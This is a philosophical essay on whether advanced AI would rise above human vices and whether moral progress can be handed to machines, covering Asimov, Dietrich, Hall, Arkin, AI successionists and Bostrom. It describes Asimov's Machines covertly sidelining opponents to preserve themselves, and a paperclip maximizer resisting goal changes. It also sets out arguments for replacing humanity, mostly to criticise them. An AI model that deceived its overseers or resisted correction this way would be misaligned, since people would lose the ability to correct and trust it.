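# Would advanced machines rise above human ideologies and vices, and can moral progress be engineered?

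## What is being claimed, and what would count as moral progress?

Writers on artificial intelligence have long entertained the idea that machines, having no tribal loyalties or appetites, could settle the conflicts that people keep failing to settle. Isaac Asimov gave the idea an early form in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, in which four computers called the Machines each plan the economy of one region of the Earth. Famine and unemployment have ended, and people no longer fight over who should own the factories, because an owner can only run them as the Machines direct. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, observes that people once thought wars over dynasties, religion and colonies were inevitable, yet fighting settled none of these quarrels, and each faded when circumstances changed. The ideological wars of the twentieth century, he adds, faded in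 the same way once robots and space travel arrived.

Then small errors appear, such as a steel company overproducing and a canal falling two months behind schedule. Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He proposes to outlaw it and to make every applicant for a senior post swear that he is not a member. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose to remove their opponents from their positions. She reasons that the Machines have to keep humanity from harm, that their own destruction is the most likely source of harm, and that they keep quiet because knowing what they are doing would make people unhappy. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov ends the story there.

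Nobody in the story becomes a better person. War has stopped and everyone has enough to eat, yet the most powerful man on Earth responds to some late deliveries by proposing a loyalty oath. Such a world may have made moral progress, or it may only have become safer and more comfortable.

The hope has since appeared outside fiction. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses the last exchange between Byerley and Calvin as an epigraph and more or less agrees with Calvin. The essay recommends a handoff, which means giving AI systems authority over most high-stakes decisions, but only after they have passed several tests, including alignment (having the motives their makers intended) and skill in philosophy.

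### Three claims that can come apart

The superiority claim is that advanced machines would be free of human ideologies and vices, and so morally better than people. The transfer claim is that people can hand moral progress over to machines, which would take it further than people can. The deliberation reply is that such a transfer may fail because moral progress depends on people reasoning with and challenging one another.

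The philosopher Eric Dietrich and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall have defended versions of the superiority claim, but the transfer claim does not follow from it without a further argument. Suppose a tutor knows far more mathematics than the boy she teaches, and does his homework for him. Every answer is right, but the boy has learned nothing. If the sums had been for a bridge, it would not matter who did them. Someone who accepts the superiority claim but rejects the transfer claim thinks morality is like the homework in the respect that matters. Someone who accepts both thinks it is more like the bridge, because a person who escapes slavery or war has escaped it no matter who did the reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison fits, and each may well fit some of what people call moral progress.

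The transfer claim can also be defended without the superiority claim. Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handoff on grounds of virtue, intellectual ability and speed, and only the first requires machines to be morally better. A machine no more honest than the average official, but much better informed and able to act in seconds, might still avert disasters that the official would not. Arguments against the superiority claim therefore weaken the case for a handoff but do not refute it.

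*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses a model to distinguish fairly precisely between good machines and good people. In the model, people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. Nobody's preferences change during a dealing, but the agents alter how much people with each kind of preference earn, which changes which preferences become common in the population. The agents' conduct and the population's mix of preferences are therefore separate quantities, and an observer could not infer from the agents' good behavior alone that the people were improving.

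The deliberation reply is compatible with the superiority claim. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which concerns the use of language models as moral assistants, presents one version of the reply. It argues that people who let AI make their moral decisions stop cultivating their own moral faculties and risk losing them. It proposes an assistant that shows its users good moral reasoning and keeps them active in the deliberation, so the reply does not require keeping AI out of ethics.

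### Ideology and vice

In its neutral sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs and values that guides a group's politics. Liberalism, socialism and the outlook of any party with a programme are ideologies in this sense. In the critical sense, an ideology also serves the interests of the group that holds it and resists evidence. A clear example is the doctrine that enslaved people were better off under their masters. It served slaveholders' interests, and its defenders did not accept escapes as evidence against it, however many there were.

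The superiority claim looks hopeless if it concerns ideology in the neutral sense. A machine that allots steel or hospital beds needs some ranking of what matters, and if many machines share the ranking and govern by it, they have an ideology. Asimov's Machines put preventing harm to humanity above everything else, and they count economic disruption as the main kind of harm. The claim is more interesting in the critical sense, but even there the story is less reassuring than it first appears. The Machines act on the belief that humanity cannot do without them. That belief protects their own position, and they quietly strip influence from people who dispute it. Asimov can stipulate that the belief is true, but people living under such a system would have trouble telling whether it was justified or self-serving.

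A vice is a settled disposition to feel, judge or act badly, such as cruelty, greed, vanity or dishonesty. A single lie or honest answer therefore doesn't establish whether someone is dishonest. A person may also avoid acting on a vice for three different reasons. Someone who has never stolen from a till may have no interest in money, may feel tempted but control it, or may never have worked near a till.

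These differences matter for machines because they emerge when circumstances change. A chatbot with no property and no rivals has had little chance to be greedy, so we can't tell from its record so far what it would do with a treasury. Bentham's Bulldog asks for two kinds of evidence before any handoff. The first is consistent good behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave, which helps to rule out lack of opportunity as the explanation. The second comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might let researchers identify its motives. Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish an absent motive from a well-controlled one, and the difference matters in practice because control can fail under pressure.

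A machine could have no vices and still not be good, just as a thermostat isn't good merely because it isn't cruel. In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Hall calls an AI without a conscience a superhuman psychopath, and such an AI need not be greedy or vain. Good principles wouldn't be enough either, since someone has to apply them. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, whom Deseret News (2026) quotes in a retelling of Asimov's story, asks how a robot ordered to protect human beings would classify a person holding a knife over a fallen soldier. The person could be an enemy or a medic. The "and so morally better" part of the superiority claim therefore depends on an unstated premise, that the machine has something to replace the vices.

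### Four things that can improve

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, concern, conduct or institutions. The end of legal slavery involved all four, but it also shows that some can improve much more than others.

People's moral beliefs became truer when they stopped thinking that one human being could rightly own another. Truer beliefs did not always bring better conduct. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong but held people in slavery until he died. Moral concern also widened, but *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (Ruiz, 2026) separates the width of concern, meaning which beings count at all, from its depth, meaning how much their interests weigh. Many people who wanted slavery abolished did not regard Black people as their equals, so their concern had widened but was still shallow.

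Institutions changed most completely, and no state today upholds a legal right to own another person. Conduct has lagged far behind. Walk Free's *Global findings* estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) divides the total into about 28 million in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages, and reports that both had risen over the previous five years. "Modern slavery" covers much more than the buying and selling of people as property, so these figures do not mean that abolition achieved little, but they do show that a change in the law is poor evidence about how people behave.

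Moral progress can also mean condemning fewer acts, not only condemning more of them or caring about more beings. In *Moral progress*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) list homosexuality and lending money at interest among the things people rightly stopped treating as wrong. They favour judging progress by several criteria at once because they think a single one blinds people to whatever it omits. On this view, a machine could be morally superior to people by one criterion and inferior by another, with no obvious way to combine the two into an overall judgement.

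Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how an improvement comes about. The broad conception, as Sauer and colleagues call it, counts any morally desirable change as moral progress, while narrow conceptions exclude some of these changes. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, distinguish three notions of increasing strength. The weakest counts any morally desirable change, including a fall in disease because some natural event wiped out the germs. They reject this as too loose. A stronger notion requires human motives to have played a part, even selfish ones. Their example is the Roman emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended citizenship to free men across the empire, perhaps to tax and recruit them. The strongest notion, moral progress "in the robust sense", requires the change to involve using or improving human moral powers, such as the capacities to make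 and appreciate moral arguments and to act from moral motives.

European homicide rates, which have fallen about fiftyfold in five and a half centuries, are a hard case for the distinction between moral improvement and robust moral progress. If the early decline happened only because kings suppressed private violence and markets rewarded peaceful dealing, it was a moral improvement but not robust moral progress. On this view, the decline became robust progress as people internalized the prohibition on killing and no longer refrained merely out of fear.

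Buchanan and Powell add that the choice between the two stronger notions makes little difference to most of their book. It makes a large difference to the transfer claim. If machines ended hunger and war while people looked on, that would be moral progress under the broad conception. Under the robust notion, the answer is less clear. People who built the machines out of moral concern would have used their moral powers at the start, and one could argue that everything afterwards came about through that act. But if later improvements owed nothing further to anybody's moral reasoning or motives, the link to human moral powers would be weak. A defender of the transfer claim can fairly give up the word "progress" and reply that the hungry have been fed. The dispute is then whether such a world lacks anything of value.

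### A standard for "better"

Calling any of these changes an improvement assumes a standard, and theories of morality differ over where that standard comes from. Moral realists, as Sayre-McCord explains in *Moral Realism* (2026), hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. In the form of realism that matters here, they are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This implies an independent standard that whole societies can miss and that a machine might in principle discover, or also miss. Anti-realists deny that such a standard exists. For them, "better" means better according to some set of values, and somebody has to specify whose. Constructivists hold that moral truths are fixed by what suitable agents would agree to or endorse under suitable conditions, for instance if all of them were well informed and none could bully the rest. Actual people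 can fall short of this standard, but it leaves open who the suitable agents are and whether machines could be among them. (Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is itself a kind of realism.) Some argue that talk of moral progress makes sense only if realism is true. Most do not accept this, and Sauer and colleagues describe accounts of progress that don't require independent moral facts, such as one on which moral norms improve when they better compensate for people's lack of altruism.

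### Engineered and cultivated improvement

Suppose a town wants cars to slow down outside its school. It can require a device in every car that limits the speed to 30 kilometres an hour on that street, or it can try to bring up drivers who look out for children. The device is an engineered improvement, which somebody designs to a specification. The careful drivers are a cultivated improvement, which grows through practice, education and argument among the people who improve. The device works from the first morning, even on drivers who don't care, but it does only what its designers thought of, so it will let a car go 30 on black ice. A careful driver slows down on the ice and keeps the habit in the next town, but this care takes years to develop, and some drivers never develop it.

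Engineering good behavior is as worthwhile as cultivating it. Hanno Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) recommends institutions that bypass the limits of evolved human psychology rather than further attempts to stretch those limits. Ruiz likewise counts laws against discrimination and protections for whistleblowers as moral progress when they make good conduct "reliable rather than heroic". But people had to argue for those laws before anyone could draft them, and engineered improvement usually depends on a good deal of earlier cultivated improvement.

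Morality as a whole is hard to engineer because it is hard to specify. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance relative to a fixed moral objective under fixed constraints. An engineer can work with that definition, but it deliberately leaves open which objective is right. Buchanan and Powell think of progress as improvement on the present, with no endpoint to measure it against. In their view, part of progress is revising the objective, as people did when they developed the concept of sexual harassment and could then name a wrong they'd had no word for. A designer working before then could hardly have included that wrong in the specification.

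Current AI models get their values partly from human writing and partly from their developers' choices. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, from which it picks up patterns of moral judgement along with grammar and facts. The developer then trains it towards chosen behaviour, typically by having people or other models rate its answers and adjusting it to make the preferred kind more likely. Bentham's Bulldog expects machines to outdo people in virtue partly because their makers build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had none. That is true of the later training, but in the earlier stage the model learns from the writing of the same people whose vices it is expected to rise above. *Bounded Morality* warns that directly imitating human moral judgements risks reproducing human limits.

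Developers also have to decide what to aim at, and they are as uncertain about moral standards as everyone else. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has written that it hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a true ethics that binds all rational agents, if one exists. If not, Claude should be good by whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into through changes that people endorse. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the company's stated ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them on reflection. The first standard is realist, the second is close to constructivism, and the third is a list drawn up by a developer. But training can't directly reward a model for matching the true ethics, only for giving answers that a person or another model has judged to be good.

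## Why do some think machines would be morally better than people?

Eric Dietrich of Binghamton University has made the fullest argument that machines would be morally better than people, first in 2001 and again in 2007 and 2011. He traces the worst human conduct to evolution, and thinks people could build machines that keep what is good in humanity and leave out the rest. J. Storrs Hall reached a friendlier conclusion in 2007 from a nearly opposite starting point. He argued that people have become much better than their ancestors even though their genes have hardly changed, and that whatever improved people could improve machines further.

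### An argument from evolved limits

Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the 2011 version, argues roughly as follows:

1. People have a moral duty to become more moral, because at their present level they still do horrible things to one another and to other animals.
2. Evolution gave people strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and these preferences stop them from improving much further.
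3. Intelligent machines would not have that evolutionary past, so they need not have the vices that came with it.
4. People can build sympathy into machines.
5. Sympathetic machines would at once be morally better than people, and they could carry on with art and science, which are among the best things people do.
6. People should therefore build these machines and then let humanity end.

Dietrich argues that people have a duty to get better at morality, though not at mathematics, because a person who falls short morally does things that should not be done. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can't improve much, since on most views nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Dietrich can answer that the point of improving is to harm as few living things as possible, and that building better beings serves the same purpose. But then the duty is to reduce harm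 rather than to improve character, and better laws could help satisfy it, as could a machine that only stopped people from hurting each other.

Dietrich's examples of evolved vice are child abuse, racism and rape. On child abuse, he relies on the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who reported in *Homicide* (1988) that step-parents kill children in their care at a far higher rate than genetic parents do. He compares this with the behavior of male langur monkeys, which kill their predecessor's infants when they take over a troop. Other researchers dispute the human data. Hans Temrin and colleagues reported in 2000 that they could not find the pattern in Swedish homicide records, although Daly and Wilson replied that the study had not properly accounted for the children's ages. The philosopher David Buller argued in *Adapting Minds* (2005) that officials may be more likely to record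 an injury as abuse when a stepfather lives in the house.

On rape, Dietrich, in *After the Humans are Gone* (2007), follows Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer, whose *A Natural History of Rape* (2000) explains it as either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of other adaptations. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry attacked the book in *Nature* the same year. They pointed out that many victims are children too young to conceive, and they objected that the by-product version is too loose to test. (Playing the violin is presumably a by-product of adaptations as well.)

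Dietrich attributes racism to group selection, the process by which groups whose members help one another outcompete groups whose members don't. Biologists disagree about how much this process shaped human beings. Dietrich concedes that historical accident decides which groups a person comes to hate, so even if group selection shaped people a great deal, history could still change racism considerably.

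Even if all these evolutionary accounts are correct, they don't show that people have reached a moral limit. Most stepfathers never hurt a child, so most of them manage to resist whatever tendency they have inherited. Dietrich says that education and a good upbringing "pretty obviously" don't work, but his own best example of moral growth is whole nations turning against slavery, and they did so with the genes they already had. Buchanan and Powell deny that evolution fixes any such limit, because they think evolved moral tendencies respond to conditions that people can change. Dietrich could make the weaker claim that evolved tendencies make improvement slow and relapse easy. That would be enough to make a machine without those tendencies attractive, but it would not show that people had nearly finished improving.

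Whether machines would lack the pull of our evolutionary past depends on how people build them. In the 2007 essay, Dietrich expected researchers to work out the algorithms that govern the human mind and then remove "at least some of the parts responsible for behaving abominably". A machine made that way would start with our vices and keep any that researchers failed to remove. Current AI models are built differently, but they learn from the writing of people who have that evolutionary past. Dietrich also predicted that a society of machines would probably contain some bad ones, which the others would have to deal with. So even Dietrich doesn't think that lacking an evolutionary past guarantees good behavior.

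### Building in sympathy

Dietrich argues that morality takes sympathy as well as intelligence, "since there are a lot of intelligent evil people out there". Because sympathy is a feeling, he thinks a moral machine would have to be conscious. He sees people as machines made of meat that have human-level intelligence and are conscious, so he concludes that anyone who builds a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly get consciousness "for free".

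Humans are evidence that at least one kind of physical thing can be both intelligent and conscious, but not that intelligence produces consciousness. People also breathe, and nobody expects intelligence to make a machine breathe. Consciousness might depend on something else that people have, such as living tissue, a body with needs, or the particular way a brain is wired.

The inference that a machine would be conscious is much stronger if the machine closely copies a brain. Dietrich cites David Chalmers for the possibility that the mind is not physical, but Chalmers thinks that a system organized like a brain in fine enough detail would be conscious. Engineers may, however, produce intelligent behavior with a very different organization. Dietrich also says that we are "clueless" about the mechanisms that produce consciousness, so it is odd that he is nearly certain the finished machines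 will have them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay about moral beliefs inside AI companies, reports that experts now take the possibility of sentient AI seriously but have no conclusive proof of it.

Dietrich then has to explain how consciousness would lead to sympathy. He says a child starts to become moral when it discovers that other people have fears, hopes and pains much like its own. The child then reasons that other people must matter too, since it matters and they are like it. Dietrich calls this step the Copernican turn, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth was not the center of the universe. He says a machine that makes this turn will feel sympathy as a result.

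But Dietrich first treats sympathy as part of the Copernican turn, and later says the turn produces sympathy. If sympathy is part of the turn, builders must put it into the machine before the machine can make the turn, and Dietrich doesn't explain how. If the turn needs no sympathy, it is a piece of reasoning, and intelligent evil people should be able to follow it and become kinder. But a con artist who preys on widowers understands that they are lonely and makes his living by exploiting it.

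The reasoning also needs a starting point. People start from the conviction that they matter, and they very probably have it because ancestors who didn't care what happened to themselves left few descendants. A machine that didn't evolve may have no such conviction to extend to others. Its builders could give it one, but that conviction could also make it selfish.

Dietrich further claims that moral machines would know slavery was wrong "the minute they considered the concept", whereas people needed thousands of years. But slaveholding societies had the concept and many clever people. Much of their error was about who counted and how much. Two reasoners can agree that everyone relevantly like oneself matters and disagree completely about who that includes. Dietrich's machines would "generalize maximally", which presumably means extending moral concern past human beings to every conscious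 creature. He thinks cockroaches are probably conscious, so the machines would also have to decide how much a cockroach matters compared with a child, which they can't do just by generalizing.

Slavery is an easy case because nearly every moral theory defended today condemns it, so it would also be easy for a machine given the moral ideas of 2011. A better test would be a machine that slaveholders had built in 1750 from their own ideas, and I doubt it would immediately condemn slavery.

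Dietrich's 2007 essay makes instant moral knowledge look even less likely. In it, he answers the objection that machines raised on pure science would feel no wonder, and so would make no art and do no deep science. He replies that philosophy would give them wonder, because its problems are so hard that even the machines could not solve them. One of the problems he lists is whether the morality of an act depends on its results or on the act itself. The machines would apparently be "far more moral than we" without knowing what makes acts right.

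### Why humanity would have to end

Dietrich says that if the machines turn out as well as he hopes, the continued existence of people would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". As evidence of the harm, he points in his 2007 essay to the mass extinction that humans are causing, and cites biologists who thought that up to a fifth of living species could disappear within thirty years. That is a strong reason to stop the damage, but it is a reason to end humanity only if nothing milder would work. Machines fit to inherit the planet could presumably stop people from clearing its forests.

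The charge that morally better machines would make human life pointless is weaker, because a person's life doesn't become pointless when someone kinder comes along. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They consider a successor only if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus has already brought humanity to the brink.

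Dietrich also assures readers that machines morally superior to us wouldn't kill us. But he has just argued that morality requires people to go, so machines that accepted his argument would believe that people were refusing to do their duty. He asks people to leave voluntarily, and sympathy might well keep the machines from forcing them out, but it would be reasonable to want more assurance than his word.

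### Better ideas and repeated dealings

Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, finds hope in the same history. Forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have essentially the same genes but live in comparative peace in societies that span continents. Hall concludes that people's ideas improved, mostly because people got smarter, though whether intelligence brings goodness is a separate dispute. Machines would consist entirely of ideas, and their builders could choose the better ones.

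Builders could also choose a machine's starting dispositions. Hall thinks children are born ready to lie and grab because their genes can't be matched in advance to the society they will meet, and readiness for the worst is the safest bet. A machine could start out cooperative and learn selfishness only if it had to. It could also lack the human concern for rank. Hall blames that concern for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, published in 1963, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. But a machine without any feelings about rank would still be deferential if its developer trained it to follow instructions.

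Hall also says that machines "will (or at least could)" have more insight into their motives than people do. People deceive themselves, he says, because the easiest way to lie undetected is to believe the lie. He describes an office at Newcastle University with an honesty box for coffee, where people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the price list carried a picture of eyes. Nobody there was thinking about the picture, and he infers that simple cues switch human honesty on and off. Later studies of watching eyes have had mixed results. Hall's "or at least could" is a sensible hedge, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and a machine could have access to them without understanding them, just as people have brains without understanding neurons.

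Hall's main argument is about trust and rests on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders swap sealed parcels, and each can send either the goods or an empty box. The numbers show what each trader gains.

| | B sends the goods | B sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends the goods** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A sends an empty box** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

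Cheating gets A 5 instead of 3 if B sends the goods, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats too. The same holds for B. Two traders who meet once and care only about their own gain will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

Repetition changes the result. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game against each other repeatedly. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A player who always cheats gets 5 against tit for tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while tit for tat gets 9. Two constant cheats earn 10 each. The cheat therefore outscores tit for tat when they meet, but earns less than players who cooperate with each other. In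 a large population with random pairing, tit for tat earns more on average than constant cheating once it makes up more than one in seventeen players.

Hall thinks machines could keep up this kind of cooperation better than people do, because they could track many more partners in more detail and, expecting to live indefinitely, couldn't count on dying before a fraud came to light. A machine might even secure cooperation when the game is played only once, by letting its partner read its program and see that it will send the goods. People get something like this effect from anger. A man with a reputation for vengeance deters thieves because they know he will chase them even if he would lose more in the chase than in the theft. Machines that could prove their intentions would not need anger. For this to work, the partner must know that the program it reads is the one running and be able to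 work out what that program will do.

Hall also cites World Bank figures from 2006 as evidence that honesty is beneficial. High-income countries had $439,063 in wealth per person, of which $353,339 was intangible, and he attributes about half of the intangible wealth to institutions. These figures suggest that societies gain from trust, but they don't show that each member gains by being trustworthy, because the person who does best in the table is one who cheats while others send the goods.

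Cooperation also depends on being able to punish cheating. The first item of Hall's own "bad news" is that machines could differ in ability much more than people do, which could remove the pressure to return favors. If B has no choice but to keep sending the goods, A earns 5 every round by cheating, or 50 over ten rounds instead of the 30 it would earn by cooperating.

Hall hopes that trade would protect the weaker party anyway. His example is a worker who can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour and a neighbor, Joe, who can make one of either. Over an eight-hour day, both gain if the fast worker makes only widgets and swaps twelve of them for Joe's eight doohickeys. This is the economists' law of comparative advantage, which shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking what the other party has. A machine that can copy itself could take Joe's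 bench and put a copy there, which would make thirty-two doohickeys a day.

Hall also expects corporate AIs to be aggressive, opportunistic and selfish, and military ones to have "different but equally disturbing" motives. He argues that somebody could, and probably would, build our baser instincts into machines. Some writers, including Steven Pinker by Hall's account, had suggested that nobody would do this and that machines would therefore need no moral restraints. Hall adds that even two machines that both sought the good of humanity would come into conflict if they understood it differently and needed the same resources.

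Selection would then work on whatever people had built. Programs whose behavior leads to more copies become more common, even if that behavior is only being useful enough for people to buy them. Hall thinks selection can sustain a human-style morality, and he notes that self-interest at least makes a machine punishable. But a product can sell because it flatters its buyers. The "self-selecting communities" of cooperators in which he pictures machines prospering also somewhat resemble the tribes Dietrich complains about, whose members were good to each other and fought outsiders. The table doesn't cover how two reliable traders treat a third party, or whether the goods are stolen.

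Hall wants humanity to remain. He worries that people may become the least honest and most selfish thinking creatures, and that machines might then refuse to deal with them. But he thinks machines could teach us morality as they teach us science, so that human conduct would improve along with theirs. He therefore defends only a mild form of the transfer claim, since his machines provide "a standard, an example, and an insightful mentor" but people would still have to learn from them.

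### Robots without fear or anger

The computer scientist James Gips observed in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1995) that very few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. The philosopher Susan Wolf had argued in 1982 that a person who was as good as possible at every moment would have no time left for music, cooking or friends. A robot has no such life to give up. Gips imagined a government or a philanthropist releasing thousands of ethical robots to help people, and wondered whether we would like the consequences.

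Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a case for robot soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He argued that a robot would not act from rage after a friend's death, and would have less reason to shoot early because it doesn't have to protect its own life. Arkin proposed software that would block any shot that broke the laws of war. He claimed only that such robots could behave better than human soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly.

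Arkin makes the right comparison, and researchers could in principle test it. But a robot that feels no anger can still misidentify people. Wallach's robot, for example, can't tell an enemy from a medic. Arkin would have his robots refuse unlawful orders, but Hall thought a machine able to question its orders on moral grounds was "anathema" to the military.

### The successionists

Others have shared Dietrich's wish for machines to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect in *Mind Children* (1988), and by 2026 journalists were calling people with such views AI successionists. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes an invitation-only symposium that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organized at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It was about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that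 people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. If machines could carry the flame further and have experiences more blissful than any of ours, he asked, shouldn't we let them? In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to hold such views, understands him to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit.

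Successionists favor machine successors for different reasons. Accelerationists such as the physicist Guillaume Verdon want more intelligence in the universe. Some utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, expect machines to be capable of far more pleasure than people are. Neither reason requires the machines to be honest or kind. *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers whether some beings might deserve more moral consideration than humans do, which is also a separate question from whether they behave better.

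Only some successionists rely on the superiority claim, as Dietrich does. Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley researcher quoted in AI Frontiers, estimates that about one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AI will be "morally superior to humans", and one in twenty because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures are his guesses, not survey results. The AI Frontiers essay counts the larger group as utilitarians, although their reason sounds at least as much like Dietrich's.

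Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides another group, people who don't want new machines to displace humanity but want to become machines themselves. Torres expects the result to be much the same for anyone who stays biological. It is not always clear which future a speaker has in mind. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's main one. As Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement. (A handoff that leaves people alive but no longer in charge is a different proposal, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found it common among people working on AI in San Francisco.)

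Charles Rubin raised a basic difficulty for all this in 2003, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis. He was writing about Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would turn themselves into software. Rubin argues that the resulting beings would be so unlike us that what attracts us about their world may have nothing to do with what they would find good. He compares us to the lemur-like animal we descend from, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by our world. We therefore cannot say that the machines' world would be better than ours, and Rubin suspects that "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence". He also doubts that the machines would live in peace, because Kurzweil himself expected them to use about half their computing power for security.

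Dietrich can avoid part of this objection, because he wants to give the machines the best of our own morality. But machines whose values are closer to ours should also value human lives more, which makes it harder to see why those lives should end. Faggella accepts that the machines would differ from us and thinks this counts in their favor. He told the symposium that asking only human questions would tie our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". Google's co-founder Larry Page made a similar point in 2015, when he accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

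The reply works against someone who thinks that only human beings count, but Rubin doesn't need to think that. A woman can believe that a conscious machine's pain matters as much as hers and still refuse to die to make room for the machine, just as she could refuse to die to make room for a happier woman. Faggella also has a problem with evidence, because if the successor's value will be of a kind we could never dream of, we can't check whether a particular machine is a worthy successor.

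Samuel answers him differently, saying that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". That gives people a good reason to want to survive, but it doesn't settle how they should treat conscious machines, which would also be valuable to themselves.

The dispute stems from Dietrich's view that preference for one's own kin and group is a root of evil. He wants machines that view all life with equal favor. The AI Frontiers essay warns against complete impartiality, because an impartial machine might give everything to whichever beings could enjoy it most. It recommends that people and machines care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them, which is a more orderly form of the preference Dietrich wants to remove. Both sides have a point, since a judge who favors her cousin in court is corrupt, but a father who feels no more for his daughter than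 for a stranger's child has something wrong with him. Builders would have to decide when partiality is a vice before they could claim to have made a machine without that vice.

### Lacking a vice and having a virtue

Men have killed rivals out of sexual jealousy. A machine that did not evolve through sexual reproduction, and did not imitate the jealousy it produced in humans, would not kill for that reason. This follows from what Dietrich and Hall say about evolution, and it would be a benefit, but it removes only one motive for killing. A machine ordered to keep a road clear might still kill a man because he was standing in it. Similarly, a machine without greed might still take everything within reach because more resources would help it do its task.

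Evolution also gave people much of what is good in them. Dietrich acknowledges that people are hardwired to be moral as well as immoral, and concern for strangers may well have grown out of concern for infants. A machine without this evolutionary past would lack a source of kindness as well as a source of cruelty. Its kindness would have to come from deliberate design or from human examples, which also include cruelty.

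Suppose one of Arkin's robots is guarding a checkpoint at night when a car comes towards it too fast. A frightened soldier might shoot, but the robot can wait because it feels no fear. If the driver is taking his wife to hospital to give birth, that may save both their lives. But for them to reach the hospital in time, the robot also has to notice that she is in labor, care about it and lift the barrier.

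## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

A more intelligent robot at that checkpoint would be more likely to work out that the woman in the car was in labor, but it might be no more likely to lift the barrier. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) distinguished moral thinking from motivation. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit". He added that its designers would have to specify its original motivations.

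Part of ethics is clearly cognitive. A woman deciding whether to move her frail father into a care home has to find out how well the home looks after people, predict how he would take the move, and notice whether she would condemn her brother for doing the same. Intelligence helps with all of this, but it would also help a nephew who wants to buy the father's house choose the best time to make his offer.

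Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, drops Bostrom's qualifier "to the extent" and counts morality as a cognitive task. Lu also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms every human at such tasks, so a superintelligence is morally superior by definition. Lu's comparison with human limits is more persuasive. People judge the same choice differently when it is reworded, can't work out what several ethical theories imply at once, and often fail to do what they sincerely intend. A superintelligence could correct for the rewording, work out the theories' implications simultaneously, and derive every decision from one "unified utility function", a formula that scores outcomes, so that no conflicting desire could override its moral intentions.

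Whether such a machine acts well then depends on what its formula scores, because a machine that scored outcomes by the number of paperclips in them would also be free of weakness of will.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), he called the general idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent's level of intelligence alone therefore doesn't tell you what its final goals are.

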